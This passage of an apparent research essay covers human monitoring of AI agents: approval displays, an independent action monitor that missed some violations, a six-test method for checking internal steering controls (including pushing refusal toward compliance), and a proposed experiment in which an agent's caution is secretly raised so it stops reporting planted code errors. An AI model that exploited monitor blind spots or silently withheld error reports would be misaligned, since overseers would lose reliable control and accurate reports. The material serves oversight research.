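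The other experiments suggest that the objection applies to some displays more than others. In the approval study, people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the screens gave more evidence, and best with the consequence screen, although workload rose from 27 to 43. The green borders improved detection and lowered mental demand, probably because they marked figures pilots were already reading. A good display for a steering control would therefore highlight something the operator already checks rather than add another account of the agent's reasoning.

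The interface should also get its facts from a source other than the agent. The approval screen's monitor recorded the agent's actions directly and ignored what the agent wrote about them. In a separate test without people, the monitor flagged only 107 of 120 violations. People in the approval study saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong one.

### Controls that nobody has tested properly

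A good display can't make up for a control that behaves unpredictably. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) proposes testing a control in six ways. Each control in the paper adjusts a few places inside a model at once, and a single number, the dose, scales all the adjustments together, as a slider would.

| Axis | Test | What an operator could expect if the control passes |
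|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the standard dose produce the intended change? | The standard setting has about the promised effect |
| Dose response | Does the effect grow steadily with the dose? | Further right means more |
| Signed reversal | Does the opposite push turn the target behaviour back into the original? | Settings below zero do the opposite of those above |
| Off-target preservation | Do answers to unrelated prompts stay the same? | Few side effects |
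| Held-out reuse | Does the control work on new prompts? | The slider works on the next job as it did on the last |
| Feedback controllability | Can a program reach a requested score by adjusting only the dose? | A self-adjusting version can hold a chosen level |

Dose response, signed reversal, off-target preservation and held-out reuse most directly affect what an operator can predict. Reachability matters less when the operator has no exact target in mind, and feedback controllability matters mainly when software sets the strength.

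For reachability, Zhang calculates

residual = ‖q − F‖ / ‖q‖

where q lists the intended change in a score for each prompt and F lists the actual changes. If a control should raise one score by 10 and raises it by 7, the residual is 0.3, which passes a limit of 0.4. Because the formula compares the changes prompt by prompt, too much effect on one prompt can't make up for too little on another.

Suppose a model's refusal score is 2 when it complies with a request and 10 when it refuses. The signed reversal test starts with an input that scores 10 and pushes the model toward compliance. If the score falls to 4, it is 6 points from refusal and 2 from compliance, a ratio of 3. This passes because Zhang requires a ratio of at least 2. If the score falls only to 8, the ratio is 0.33, which fails.

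One test isn't enough. Zhang built 48 refusal controls, and in all of them the score rose with each increase in dose, but none passed the reversal test or reached its target at the standard dose. An operator who had tried only positive settings could reasonably but mistakenly expect negative ones to work.

Other controls were meant to push a model toward particular answers to science and mathematics questions. When Zhang built them from directions averaged over example questions, half moved the model steadily toward the intended answer as their strength increased, and the other half moved it steadily away. The controls differed only in the random choices made while building them, so a developer who built and checked just one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

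The controls did much better when Zhang calculated a new direction from two contrasting versions of each test question. An operator wouldn't have such a pair mid-job, so the averaged directions are closer to a real slider. On new questions, the controls recovered only about 2% of the intended change when everything was fixed in advance, but about 99% when Zhang kept the same places inside the model and recalculated the strengths. Controls for sentiment transferred much better, recovering about 94% on average with two of the methods, though results varied widely between runs.

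These experiments used models with at most four billion parameters and mostly measured which words the model was about to write, so the figures don't predict how a caution slider would behave on a large agent. A developer could still reuse the tests by replacing the word scores with counts of the agent's actions, such as how many planted errors it reports, and publish the results beside the slider.

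### Measuring what operators know

Researchers can measure mode awareness in three main ways. They can freeze the task, hide the display and ask for the current state. This gives a clear answer, but Sarter and Woods warned that the question can alert people. Researchers can also ask what the system will do next, which tests whether people understand the state as well. Finally, they can stage an unannounced change and time how long people take to respond.

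*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers staged such changes for 20 Boeing 747 pilots, apparently the same experiment that included the descent that never began. During a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the researchers artificially changed the mode labels three times and tracked the pilots' eyes, then tested their knowledge of the system afterwards. The knowledge test matters because a pilot who does nothing may have missed the label or may not know what it means. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the best evidence of awareness, since a pilot who takes it has probably noticed and understood the change.

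A staged change would suit the self-adjusting caution slider, which stays at 5 while the applied strength varies. An experiment could work like this:

1. **Test the agent first.** Run it many times at applied strengths of 1 and 4, with errors planted in the code. Suppose it reports 90% of them at 1 and 10% at 4.
2. **Teach the operators.** Let them practise until they can state what the agent does at each strength. Later failures are then unlikely to come from never having learned it.
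3. **Give them other work.** Operators review a colleague's code while the agent runs. One group sees only the slider, a second also sees the applied strength, and a third also feels a vibration when the strength passes 3.
4. **Stage the change.** Partway through, raise the applied strength from 1 to 4 without telling anyone. Five minutes later, the agent meets a planted error and doesn't report it.
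5. **Time the response.** Record when each operator first opens the raw log, lowers the slider or stops the agent. A response before the planted error must come from the display or from luck, while a later one may come from the agent's behaviour.
6. **Ask questions only at the end.** Hide the screen and ask what strength is active, whether the agent will report the next error, and how sure the operator is.

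Each operator should get only one staged change, because anyone who has caught one will look for another. The experiment would therefore need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference as large as 83% against 97%.

The answers would help explain why someone failed to respond:

| Current strength | Next action | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Missed the change |
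| Right | Wrong | Saw the strength but didn't apply what it means, like the nine pilots |
| Right | Right | Knew, but saw no need to act, or realised only when asked |

The confidence ratings would show whether a display makes people more confident when they are wrong, as happened with the browser agent. Some sessions should contain no change, so that researchers can count how often operators step in for no reason. Operators would soon turn off a vibration that made them stop a properly working agent every few minutes, even though it would score well on detection.
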